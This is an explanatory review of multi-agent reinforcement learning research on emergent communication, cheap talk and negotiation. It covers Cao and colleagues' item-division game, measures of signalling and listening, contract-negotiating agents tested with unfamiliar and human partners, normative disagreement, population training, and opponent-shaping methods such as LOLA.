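In Cao and colleagues' game, two agents divide a pool of zero to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent has a private value for one unit of each kind, a whole number from 0 to 10. The agents take turns either accepting the partner's latest proposal or making their own by naming how many of each item they want to keep. Both get nothing if the turns run out before anyone accepts, or if one accepts a proposal that asks for more items than exist. The turn limit varies at random from 4 to 10, which prevents the last-turn ultimatums described earlier.

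The researchers opened and closed two channels. On the proposal channel, the partner sees the proposed division, which takes effect if the partner accepts. On the symbol channel, an agent sends up to six symbols from an alphabet of eleven. The symbols have no meaning at first and don't commit the sender to anything. If the proposal channel is closed, the agents still make proposals, but the partner can only accept them unseen. An agent could therefore signal that it is leaving the cherries to its partner while proposing to keep them all.

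One transcript of two selfish agents using proposals shows ordinary haggling. The pool holds five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. Agent A values them at 8, 7 and 1 points each, and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A opens by asking for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although there is only one strawberry. B asks for four peppers and two cherries, and A drops its demand for strawberries. B then asks for four peppers and one cherry, which gives B 35 points and leaves A with 37. Their combined 72 points are about 94 per cent of the 77 that the best possible division would yield. Across all the games, the first agent's final reward was 0.24 below the value of its opening demand, and the second agent's was 0.18 below, which suggests that both made concessions.

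Cao and colleagues trained 20 pairs from different random starting points for each combination of reward and channel. These are the average joint scores, as a fraction of the largest total available:

| Agents | Proposals | Symbols | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | about 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The selfish agents did no better with symbols than in silence, while the prosocial agents did best with symbols alone. The researchers took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge.

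### What silence is worth

Without visible proposals, the selfish agents did not negotiate successfully, despite a joint score of 0.75. They asked for everything, and in each game one of them got it and the other got nothing. The joint score doesn't show how the points were divided. An agent that takes the whole pool earns 5 points per item on average. If every item went to whichever agent valued it more, the average would be 6.8. Taking everything therefore yields about 73 per cent of the available total, close to what the selfish pairs scored with symbols or with no channel.

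The prosocial agents did even better without a channel, with trained pairs reaching 95 per cent of the available total. If one agent simply kept every kind of item it valued at 6 or more and left the rest, using no information about its partner, the pair would get about 93 per cent. Talk could add at most five percentage points to the trained pairs' result, and it added four. The results also became more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 0.11 to 0.02. But this experiment is a weak test of how useful talk can be, because the agents had so little left to gain.

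In one prosocial transcript, for example, agent A proposes to keep all the cherries and the single strawberry. B replies with a string of symbols, and A then gives up the strawberry, which is worth 9 points to A and 10 to B. This change raises their combined score from 72 to 73.

Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from their messages. With prosocial pairs, it guessed 81 per cent of agent B's values correctly but only 26 per cent of agent A's, compared with 20 per cent when guessing without the messages. B had evidently learned to report its values and A to work out the division, although the rules gave them the same role. With selfish pairs, whose messages mostly repeated a single symbol, the network guessed 21 and 25 per cent correctly.

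### Checking that anyone is listening

A message may carry information without changing what the listener does. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where a speaker's messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do, from positive listening, where messages change the listener's behaviour. Guessing a speaker's values from its messages tests only for positive signalling.

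An agent's messages can predict its actions without informing the other agent. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games with partly conflicting payoffs. In each round, both agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then chose their actions at the same time. One agent's messages came to predict its next action, as if it were announcing a plan. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced their messages with random symbols before delivery. The link between the message an agent chose and its action was about as strong, with a score of 0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest games, even though the other agent never received the original message.

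This happened because the same internal layers of the network fed both the choice of action and the choice of message, which correlated the two without benefiting the agents. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. The listeners had little reason to attend to the messages anyway, because they could predict their partner's action about as well from the payoff table alone. In bargaining, by contrast, each side has private values to reveal.

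To test for listening, researchers hold everything else in the situation fixed, swap the message for each possible alternative, and record how the listener's action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues summarise the change as

I = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

where m is the message and a the listener's action. Suppose a buyer accepts an offer with probability 0.9 after one symbol and 0.3 after another, and the two symbols are equally common. The influence is then about 0.30 bits. If the buyer accepts with probability 0.6 after either symbol, it is zero. In the trained pairs, this measure was within 2 per cent of its no-effect value in 89 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest.

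Simpler tests can mislead. Cutting off the messages after training may make an agent perform worse simply because its network was never trained on an empty channel. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that an agent trained with a channel may also outperform one trained without it, even if it communicates nothing, because the extra parts of the network help it learn.

That caution applies to an odd result in the appendix of Cao and colleagues' paper. With a fixed limit of ten turns, selfish agents' score rose from 0.23 without a channel to 0.74 with symbols. The higher score is again about what a pair earns when one agent takes everything. The symbols may have helped the agents settle who would give way, or the additional input may just have made training easier.

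### Is conflict to blame?

Cao and colleagues support their conclusion by citing Crawford and Sobel, arguing that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. In Crawford and Sobel's model, communication stops only when the divergence passes a certain threshold, and smaller conflicts still allow some. The model also doesn't apply directly to the item game, where both sides have private information, they exchange several messages, and some honest statements would benefit them both. Theory therefore doesn't settle how much the selfish agents should have been able to communicate.

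The researchers suspected that the one-shot design was part of the reason. Their agents have no memory of earlier games, so an agent that signals one thing and proposes another faces no consequences in later games. Partners who meet repeatedly can stop believing a liar, which is also why unenforced agreements can be worth making in the board game Diplomacy.

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) measured how conflict affects communication in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. In their game, the sender has a target on a circle and the receiver has another a fixed angle away. Only the sender sees where its target is. It sends a message, the receiver picks a point on the circle, and each agent's loss is the distance between that point and its own target. At 0° the agents want the same thing, and at 180° one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. Agents trained with standard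 methods learned to communicate under partial conflict, but they communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all from 120° upwards.

With their targets 120° apart, the agents were still missing a chance to help each other. If the receiver guesses blindly, each agent's average loss is 90°, while a point halfway between the targets would reduce each loss to 60°. But if the sender got the receiver to pick the sender's target, the receiver would lose 120° and do better by ignoring the messages. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore separate communication from manipulation, in which a message changes the receiver's behaviour for the sender's benefit alone. The receiver listens in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking whether both agents benefit.

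The same researchers returned to the item game and failed to reproduce Cao and colleagues' result with symbols. They also found that one agent in a selfish pair tended to dominate, and that when agents could hide their proposals, the dominant agent hid its own. An agent that already gets most of the value has little reason to inform its partner. Selfish agents did communicate after the researchers changed the rule for how a negotiation ends, which is strong evidence that cooperative motives are not necessary. The agents need a game in which both benefit from communicating, and the original rules often failed to provide one.

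### Why even partners with the same goal may stay silent

Agents can also fail to communicate when their interests don't conflict. At the start of training, a speaker's symbols are random, so the listener learns to ignore them. The speaker then gains no reward by making its symbols meaningful. The entropy bonus makes this worse by rewarding the speaker for staying close to random.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simple cooperative task. A speaker and a listener each see a handwritten digit, the speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener must name the sum of the two digits. Both receive a reward of 1 if the answer is right. Without communication, the highest average reward they can achieve is about 0.1. With ordinary training, none of the 50 runs exceeded 0.2.

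The researchers then gave the agents additional training goals. The one for signalling builds on the mutual information between a message m and everything x that the speaker has experienced so far:

I(m, x) = H(m) − H(m | x).

This quantity is high if the speaker uses many different symbols overall but chooses consistently within each situation. Maximising it directly worked poorly, so Eccles and colleagues rewarded variety across situations and steered the randomness within each situation towards a moderate target. The listening goal rewards the listener for acting differently than it would have without the messages. Each goal gives one agent a reason to start using the channel, so that the other has something to learn from, without specifying what any symbol should mean.

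Runs succeeded 98 per cent of the time with the signalling goal, 88 per cent with the listening goal, and 100 per cent with both. In a longer game, where one agent can see treasure in a tunnel that only the other can reach, using both goals raised the success rate from 28 to 94 per cent.

A silent channel is therefore poor evidence that the agents had nothing to gain from talking. But poor learning may not explain why Cao and colleagues' selfish agents failed to communicate, because the prosocial ones learned to use the same channel with the same algorithm. Weak incentives and poor learning probably reinforce each other, because a speaker with little incentive to inform its partner gives the partner little to learn from. Eccles and colleagues tested only agents with a shared reward and left open the question of mixed motives. They also warned that these goals could harm a self-interested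 agent, since a partner can exploit one that always reveals what it knows or always reacts to what it hears.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied self-interested agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In both, each agent earns rewards by collecting apples. Everyone does better if the agents look after the shared resource, but each is tempted to leave that to the others. When the agents could send each other symbols but were rewarded only for apples, they showed almost no sign of using the symbols to coordinate.

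Jaques and colleagues then rewarded each speaker for changing what the others did. The bonus compares a listener's action probabilities after the actual message with its probabilities averaged over the messages the speaker might have sent. The part of the listener's network that chooses actions still learned only from apples, so listeners could ignore messages that didn't help. Groups with the bonus collected more apples for most of training in both games. Across 100 training conditions, the agents that messages influenced most also tended to get more reward themselves, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages being useful to listeners but doesn't prove it.

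This may not count as talk between parties in conflict. In Cleanup, the best results came when the part of the network that chose the messages was rewarded only for influencing other agents, not for collecting apples, so it had no incentive to mislead them about the apples. Jaques and colleagues also note that their agents interact repeatedly, so an unreliable speaker would lose its influence, and that results might differ in one-off encounters. Eccles and colleagues saw no significant gain from a similar bonus in the digit task and the treasure game; a speaker can influence others with messages that don't depend on what it sees.

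### Learners that never settle

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) returns to the original model but replaces the speaker with an advisor that learns from its own payoffs which message to send. The advisor uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each situation and favours the messages with the highest estimates. The receiver always responds in the best way to the advisor's current habits.

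When the advisor and receiver want the same thing, the advisor learns to inform the receiver even if its messages are initially unrelated to the situation. If it happens to use one message slightly more often in a particular situation, the receiver's response to that message shifts slightly towards what suits that situation. Using the message there then brings a higher reward, so the advisor does so more often. With 21 possible situations and uninformative messages at the start, all 1,000 simulated runs ended with at least 98 per cent of the value of full honesty. None reached 100 per cent, even without a conflict of interest, because the advisor keeps experimenting, which means the receiver can never be sure that a message means what it usually means. The receiver therefore responds cautiously, the advisor learns to exaggerate to compensate, and extreme situations end up sharing a message.

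Calvano and colleagues prove that this kind of learning has no stable outcome when the advisor prefers higher actions than the receiver does, so even the equilibria with ranges, like the one with "small" and "large", don't last. In simulations, the advisor typically used one message for all situations above a threshold and a nearly separate message for each situation below it. But in each situation below the threshold, the advisor had a reason to send the message for the next one up. Once the receiver adjusted, that message no longer helped the advisor, which switched to others. The meanings of the messages kept changing, but the messages stayed informative enough that both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model.

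Learning agents can thus tell each other more than the best equilibrium would allow, and a code that keeps shifting can still carry information. But the receiver in this model always knows the advisor's current habits, which no bargaining partner does. Calvano and colleagues mention earlier simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learn and much information still gets through, so this assumption may not be essential. Neither study covers bargaining in which both sides have private information and must agree on a deal.

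Noise has a different effect in a larger population. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) simulates agents that exchange cheap talk with their neighbours in a network before playing a social dilemma, a game in which each agent is better off defecting but all are better off if everyone cooperates. Cooperation survived when the agents behaved partly at random. The network helps sustain cooperation because cooperative neighbours benefit each other, which is support that an isolated pair of negotiators who meet once doesn't have.

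Language models don't have to invent a code, since they already share one. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models each claim resources from a limited supply, and a round fails if their claims exceed it. Under competitive conditions, free conversation raised joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent. Much of the gain came from avoiding collisions, as the share of rounds that stayed within the supply rose from 21.8 to 69.5 per cent. The share that reached the best joint result rose only from 7.5 to 33.0 per cent. Talk about who will take what is easy to believe, because both sides lose if they collide. The experiment gives less reason to trust what a model says about how much it needs. As of April 2026, few studies had examined how language models use talk to pursue their own goals over long games, according to *Cooperate to Compete* (2026).

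## Do trained negotiators cope with unfamiliar partners?

A company that deployed a trained negotiating agent would need it to bargain with people and with other companies' programs, so the most informative tests use partners that the agent did not train with.

### Contract agents from separate runs

Sunder and colleagues ran such a test with their four kinds of contract agent, PP, PS, SP and SS, named by the agent's own reward (prosocial or selfish) and then its training partner's. The agents in these five pairs had never met before:

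| Pair | Deals reached (%) | Optimal, of all talks (%) | Optimal, of deals reached (%) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP and SS | 59.00 | 55.81 | 94.59 | 0.42 and 0.48 |
| SP and PP | 90.43 | 64.28 | 71.08 | 0.71 and 0.45 |
| SS and PS | 93.03 | 69.43 | 74.63 | 0.70 and 0.50 |
| SS and PP | 90.01 | 69.80 | 77.54 | 0.75 and 0.44 |
| PS and PP | 97.96 | 62.55 | 63.85 | 0.68 and 0.51 |

All five pairs of unfamiliar partners reached optimal deals less often than the weakest pair that had trained together, which reached them in 74.88 per cent of all talks. The unfamiliar pairs also had lower joint scores, at 1.20 or less, compared with 1.23 or more for pairs that had trained together.

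The two prosocial agents, PS and PP, nearly always agreed, after about 10 offers, but more than a third of their contracts were not optimal. The two selfish agents, SP and SS, made excellent contracts, but 41 per cent of their talks ended without one. Both had learned with a partner that gave way. SP's partner was prosocial, and SS was the higher-scoring of the two selfish agents from its run and the only one of them that the researchers entered in this test.

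If the averages count failed talks as zero, a completed deal between SP and SS was worth 1.53 to the pair. That is more than the 1.40 available in an average negotiation, so they must have agreed mainly when their values happened to fit together well. Sunder and colleagues don't state how they count failures, but they can't have used the training penalty of −0.5, because each agent's average for a completed deal would then have to be above 1, the most any contract can be worth.

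Unfamiliar partners lowered the prosocial agents' scores more than the selfish agents' scores. SP, a selfish agent, scored 0.73 with its training partner and 0.71 with PP, a prosocial agent it had not trained with. PP scored about 0.65 with other prosocial agents but only 0.44 or 0.45 with the selfish agents.

Sunder and colleagues also arranged the score gaps in a matrix, where each entry is the row agent's score minus the column agent's:

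| | SP | PS | PP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| SP | | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| PS | | | 0.17 |

The gaps grow from left to right and shrink from top to bottom. SS beats SP by a little, SP beats PS by more, and SS beats PS by more still. The researchers call this consistent behaviour because the agents keep the same order of toughness whichever partner they face. Consistent agents can still negotiate poorly, as SP and SS do with each other. The order also comes from a single training run for each pair, and the less successful SS agent might have ranked lower.

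### One sequence for every opponent

Toughness works against soft partners but fails against tough ones, so Sunder and colleagues tried to build an agent that could switch between tough and soft behavior. Their "meta agent" is a network that takes as input the offers all four agents would make and selects one to send. It trained against the same four agents with their weights fixed, facing a randomly chosen one for 100 negotiations at a time. Its reward was the sum of both parties' scores.

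The meta agent reached deals in 86 to 94 per cent of talks with each of the four agents, with joint scores between 1.20 and 1.26. It scored higher than both prosocial agents but lower than both selfish ones, earning 0.54 to SS's 0.66 and 0.55 to SP's 0.71. Its score with SP equalled that of PS, which had trained with SP from the start.

It did this without adapting its choices to the opponent. Against all four, it started with SP's selfish offers, then used PS's and then PP's, and it never chose SS. Only how far it got through this sequence before the talks ended varied. Sunder and colleagues suggest that an opponent's character is hard to infer from a few moves, so the agent settled on the simplest policy that worked with everyone.

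The reward probably contributed too, because it counted a point for the opponent as much as a point for the meta agent. The meta agent therefore gained nothing by resisting a tough opponent or by taking more from a soft one. It only had to avoid failed talks and wasteful contracts. Gradual concession does this fairly well without identifying the opponent, because an easy opponent settles early and a stubborn one waits for the generous offers. Talks lasted 13 offers on average against PS and more than 20 against SP. The experiment doesn't include a meta agent with a selfish reward, which would have had more reason to tell its opponents apart.

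### Thirty-eight people

The meta agent had trained against all four of its test opponents, so the first unfamiliar partners it faced were human. Sunder et al. asked 38 colleagues to play three rounds against each of the five agents.

| Agent | Deals reached (%) | Agent won, of deals (%) | Agent won, of all games (%) | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 72 | 68 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
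| SS | 74 | 61 | 45 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Meta | 88 | 47 | 41 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| PS | 93 | 40 | 37 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| PP | 87 | 37 | 32 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The published win rates, shown in the third column, exclude games without a deal. We can infer this because the percentages only fit whole numbers of games if those games are left out. SP's figures, for example, fit 101 games and 73 deals, of which SP won 50, the human won 15 and 8 were ties. SP therefore outscored people in about half of its games, although its published win rate is 68 per cent. Across the five agents, the percentages imply 500 games, 70 fewer than planned.

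The average scores, by contrast, seem to count failures as zeros. Counting them as −0.5 would again put SP's average for a completed deal above the maximum of 1. With failures as zeros, SP earned about 0.84 per deal but reached a deal in only 72 per cent of its games, while PP earned 0.66 per deal and reached one in 87 per cent. These differences almost cancel out, so the agents' own scores only range from 0.57 to 0.61. With about 100 games per agent, a gap that small could easily be chance. The humans' scores vary much more, from 0.39 to 0.62. A company that chose a selfish agent would therefore have gained little, at a large loss to its customers.

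The payment scheme may have made the selfish agents look worse at closing deals. The researchers told people to maximise their scores but rewarded them for each game in which they outscored the agent. Someone who expected to score lower than the agent had no financial reason to accept a deal, even one that would have earned them points.

The meta agent's nearly equal record against people, 39 wins to 37, shows only that the two sides were well matched. Sunder and colleagues take it as evidence that the agent emulates human behaviour, but PS, a fixed prosocial policy, also tied with people on average score.

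### What a name tag adds

An agent that can't read its partner's character from a few offers might still recognise a partner it has met before. Cao and colleagues tested this in their item-division game by training one agent against a community of ten, with either one or five prosocial members and the rest selfish. In some runs, each member had a name tag, and the agent could learn a set of numbers for each name. They then tested the agent against only the prosocial members.

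Name tags mainly helped selfish agents exploit prosocial ones. Without name tags, a selfish agent that moved first and whose partner could see its proposals took 81 per cent of the value it could have had from the community's only prosocial member. Name tags raised this share to 96 per cent, and from 82 to 100 per cent when the community had five prosocial members. Without tags, the agent needed a policy that also worked on selfish members, who would refuse to hand over everything. When proposals were hidden and agents could exchange only symbols, the selfish agent took at least 97 per cent even without tags, so adding them made almost no difference.

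Name tags changed a prosocial agent's score, which is the joint payoff, by between −0.02 and +0.04. The numbers the agent learned for each name still separated selfish members from prosocial ones, even when this didn't improve the deals.

Prosocial agents learned to do better with the symbols than without them in only one of these communities, and it had no name tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with tags could rely on them and ignore the messages. Even in that community, the members didn't share a language. They all negotiated with the same agent, but how often one pair used particular combinations of symbols was almost unrelated to how often another pair did, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.27.

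Knowing a partner's name does not help an agent that has never encountered that partner. Every partner in this test also took part in training, so the experiment measures how well an agent tells familiar partners apart.

### Fair-minded agents that disagree about fairness

Unsurprisingly, two selfish agents clash when each has learned that its partner gives way. Agents that both try to be fair can also fail to agree. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game in which two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

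An agent that maximises the total payoff would choose B, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. One that maximises the worse-off party's payoff would choose S. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two parties' expected payoffs. If a coin that both can see lands on B with probability p, those payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p, and their product is greatest at p = 0.5. Under this standard, a fair coin should decide, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. None of the three standards favours a party because of who it is, and two companies could reasonably train their agents on different ones. If one agent insists on B and the other on S, neither gets anything.

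Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It requires an asymmetry between the parties, which most real negotiations have. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for B and 2 and 3 for S, it wouldn't arise, because every impartial standard would lead to tossing a fair coin.

In a larger experiment, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They can only collect a "cooperation" coin together, and always doing so gives the highest total payoff, but one agent gains more from these coins than the other. Each agent can also collect "disagreement" coins of its own colour by itself, so the result is more equal if the disadvantaged agent takes some of them. The agents play a version of tit-for-tat. Each learns one policy that is best by its own standard, and another that punishes a partner for departing from the first. The standard is either the total payoff or the total payoff minus a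 penalty for inequality.

Stastny and colleagues scored the pairs on a scale where 0 is a breakdown of cooperation and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards. Two agents that cared about the total scored 0.82, and two that disliked inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one seating and 0.92 when the agents swapped places. This is probably because different standards clash only when each agent's standard favours itself. If the advantaged agent is the one that dislikes inequality, it offers more than its partner asks for. In the low-scoring seating, the agents can mistake a partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punish the partner.

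The researchers address this by letting an agent accept more than one standard. If its partner seems to be following another standard on its list, the agent may switch to that one, and it only punishes behaviour that fits none of them. Making one of the clashing agents flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was made flexible. However, a flexible agent ends up following any standard on its list that a rigid partner insists on. In the game with B and S, a flexible first agent gets 2 instead of 4 when its partner always insists on S. This gives other companies a reason to build rigid agents.

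The agents in these experiments also had access to each other's rewards. Contract negotiators don't have this information, and without it an agent would have much more difficulty telling whether a partner is following an unfamiliar standard of fairness or just being greedy.

### Training against a growing population

Another approach is to make the training partners more varied. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes several ways to do this in purely cooperative games. One of them, fictitious co-play, saves agents from the start, middle and end of several self-play runs and trains a new agent to work with all of them.

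*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) applied population training to Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in which two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and basketballs. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but they may value the items differently and can't see each other's values. They take turns making proposals, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten turns.

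The training method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), begins with one simple policy for each side, such as playing at random. The researchers run every policy on one side against every policy on the other and record the payoffs. A rule then sets how often each existing policy appears as an opponent. One rule picks the mixture with the largest product of the two sides' gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution. A new policy for each side trains against the resulting mixture and joins the population, and the cycle repeats. The opponents stay fixed while each new policy trains, which avoids the difficulty in self-play of learning against opponents that keep changing.

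The new policies also search ahead during play. Before each move, the agent draws guesses about its partner's hidden values from a neural network that has learned which values tend to go with which offers. It also estimates which member of the population its partner resembles. If two members seemed equally likely at first, and one makes the observed offers four times as often as the other, the agent considers that one four times as likely. It simulates how the talks might continue under many such guesses and makes the move it tried most often in those simulations.

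Li and colleagues chose five agents from a pool of 113 to play against people: two competitive agents, the most cooperative, the fairest (the one with the smallest payoff gaps against the others), and one trained by ordinary self-play without search. They recruited participants online and paid them 10 cents per point, which gave people a reason to accept any profitable deal. The agents played 547 games against 129 people, and another 483 games between people served as a comparison.

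| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People playing each other earned 6.93 points each. When people played the agents, only games with the fair agent came close to this score, averaged over both sides, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. The fair agent was chosen for its equal splits with other programs, but it reached this average by being generous to people. They earned 1.41 points more than it did, the largest average gap among the five agents.

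As in the contract trial, the choice of agent affected people's scores more than the agents' own. People's scores ranged from 5.14 to 7.39 points and the agents' from 5.49 to 6.50, with confidence intervals that mostly overlap. Success against programs also did not reliably predict success with people. Li and colleagues picked the two competitive agents because they did well against strong opponents in the pool, but these agents earned the fewest points with people. The self-play agent scored higher with people, averaging 6.50 points, than with a copy of itself, where it averaged 4.85.

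The deal rates were 96.2 per cent with agents and 99.8 per cent between people, but these figures leave out games that hit the two-minute limit. That happened in 15.2 per cent of games with agents and 6.3 per cent of games between people. Counting these games as failures would lower the deal rates to about 82 and 94 per cent. Part of the difference may be due to the agents waiting about ten seconds before each move to seem more human.

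The study can't show how much the population contributed, because the self-play agent also lacked search. *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) offers a better comparison. It tests 17 methods, including three simple rules such as never agreeing, on Deal or No Deal, and pairs up agents from ten runs of each. Its main measure is regret, the number of points a player loses by using a given method instead of the best one available, when its partner uses an equilibrium mixture of the methods.

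In the plain ten-round game, the best method combined self-play training with search during play and had a regret of 0.002 points. PSRO's regret was 0.42, lower than the 0.72 and 0.77 of two standard self-play methods. Fictitious co-play did worse than both, at 1.12, but its regret fell to 0.36 in a version with a penalty for delay, because its agents agree readily. For the two standard self-play methods, the best reply was often an agent from the same method, which suggests that these agents are best suited to partners trained the same way. But another self-play method had a regret of only 0.045 without search. Population training therefore seems to help, but the choice of learning algorithm and the use of search made at least as much difference.

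### Partners that keep changing

Training against more realistic opponents can also make an agent concede too much. In the freight market that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated, the carrier that had trained only in one-to-one talks won few shipments when shippers were scarce. A second carrier, trained alongside one or two rivals, won a shipment at least 91 per cent of the time in every market condition. But when there were as many carriers as shippers, its average margin was only 29 dollars, compared with 90 for the first carrier. The version that played as a shipper opened with an offer close to the worst price it could accept, and its partners accepted at once.

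De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to an input that describes how the agent's other negotiations are going. In training the agent had only one negotiation at a time, so this input never varied and the agent couldn't learn to hold out when its other negotiations were going well. The reward may also have contributed. The agent was penalized 0.5 for failing to agree and 0.15 for losing the shipment to a rival, so winning at almost any price scored better than not winning. A simple hand-written strategy won shipments just as reliably, so the high success rate isn't clear evidence for training with rivals.

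Language models can apply what they learn to new partners in at least some cases. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer reached a deal in 75 per cent of negotiations with a seller model it had not encountered in training, up from 60.5 per cent before training, and got much better terms.

A fixed policy can produce different results when its partners change. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) followed an agent called Milton in a live bargaining contest with between 460 and 490 participants. Milton ranked 11th on 28 August, 4th on 29 August and 96th on 30 August. Its bargaining policy stayed the same throughout, and both before and after the 29th it reached agreement in 99 per cent of games and took 49 per cent of the payoff.

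## Can an agent cooperate without being exploited?

The prosocial agents that Cao and colleagues trained did well with each other, but a selfish partner could take nearly everything from them. A more useful agent would cooperate with partners that cooperate and stop when a partner takes advantage. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) trained agents to do this in a simplified version of the item-division game.

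### A game in which greed always pays

In the simplified game, two agents bid at the same time for each item, and a bid can be any amount from 0 to 5. An agent that bids p for an item worth v to it receives

r = p·v / max(5, p + q),

where q is the partner's bid. If the two bids add up to 5 or less, each agent gets the share it asked for. If they add up to more, the agents divide the item in proportion to their bids. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, and both agents can see these values.

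Suppose there are two items, and each agent has a different favourite, which it values at 5 points, while it values the other item at 1. A greedy agent bids 5 on both items, while a restrained agent bids 5 on its favourite and 0 on the other. Two restrained agents each get all of their favourite, worth 5 points. Two greedy agents each get half of both items, worth 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 points. If only one agent is greedy, it gets all of its favourite and half of the other item, worth 5.5 points, and its partner gets the other half of that item, worth 2.5 points.

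| | Partner restrained | Partner greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent restrained | 5 and 5 | 2.5 and 5.5 |
| Agent greedy | 5.5 and 2.5 | 3 and 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its partner does, an agent earns 0.5 points more by being greedy and lowers its partner's payoff by 2.5, so if both agents follow their own interest, each gets 3 points instead of 5. Duque and colleagues describe the restrained bid as 1 rather than 0, but the payoffs they report against a greedy agent (0.25 for a restrained agent and 0.30 for a greedy one, on a smaller scale) fit a bid of 0. A bid of 1 would give the same dilemma with slightly lower stakes. Two restrained agents would get 4.33 each, two greedy agents would get 3 each, and if only one were greedy, it would get 4.67 and its partner 2.67.

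A single round offers no solution, but the agents play many rounds and can see the previous round's bids. Suppose the partner follows tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. If the agent is greedy for one round and then returns to restraint, it gains 0.5 in the first round and loses 2.5 in the next, when the partner retaliates. Restraint is therefore better as long as the next round counts for at least a fifth as much as the present one.

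Duque and colleagues removed the original game's alternating offers, hidden values and rule that agents earn nothing without a deal. They made the values public because their method uses estimates of the partner's payoffs in training, which would have been an unfair advantage over ordinary learners if the values were hidden. Public values make cooperation much easier to enforce. If an agent bids 5 on an item worth 1 to it, its partner knows that the bid is greedy. With hidden values, the partner couldn't tell whether the bid was honest, and might retaliate against an agent that had done nothing wrong. The results therefore concern how to sustain a good division over repeated deals much more than how to find one.

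Duque and colleagues first trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. These agents learned to bid high on everything. Agents trained with PPO on the sum of both payoffs cooperated with each other, but they kept cooperating when a greedy agent exploited them. Agents trained with the new method, Advantage Alignment, cooperated with each other and were not exploited by an agent that always bid 5. In a sample game, they opened greedily and became more restrained over several rounds.

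The researchers ran training ten times for each method. Because training was unstable, they used the version of each agent with the best return during training instead of the final one. An agent that always bids 5 is also fairly easy to resist, because it never tests how much the other agent will tolerate.

### Looking ahead through the partner's learning step

The ordinary learners fail because each treats its partner's policy as fixed when it computes an update, ignoring how its own behaviour affects what the partner learns. An ordinary learner can still learn restraint if its partner's current policy retaliates against greed. But early in training, the partner's bids are unlikely to depend much on what the agent did before, so greed earns about 0.5 more per round and both agents learn to be greedy.

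Opponent shaping adds the missing effect. The earliest method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, simulates one learning step by the partner. An ordinary learner tries to increase its expected payoff V¹(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the agent's and the partner's networks. A LOLA agent tries to increase

V¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = α ∇V²(θ₁, θ₂).

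Here V² is the partner's expected payoff, the gradient is with respect to the partner's weights, and α is the size of the partner's step. Since that step depends on θ₁, the agent can increase its own payoff by changing what the partner will learn.

In the bidding game, suppose the agent is more likely, by a margin d, to show restraint after a restrained bid by the partner than after a greedy one. A greedy bid then gains the partner 0.5 points now but loses it an average of 2.5d points in the next round. If d is greater than 0.2, the partner's learning step moves it towards restraint, and each restrained bid by the partner gains the agent 2.5 points. An ordinary update ignores this benefit because it arises only after the partner has changed. LOLA includes it in the update, and LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners end up always defecting.

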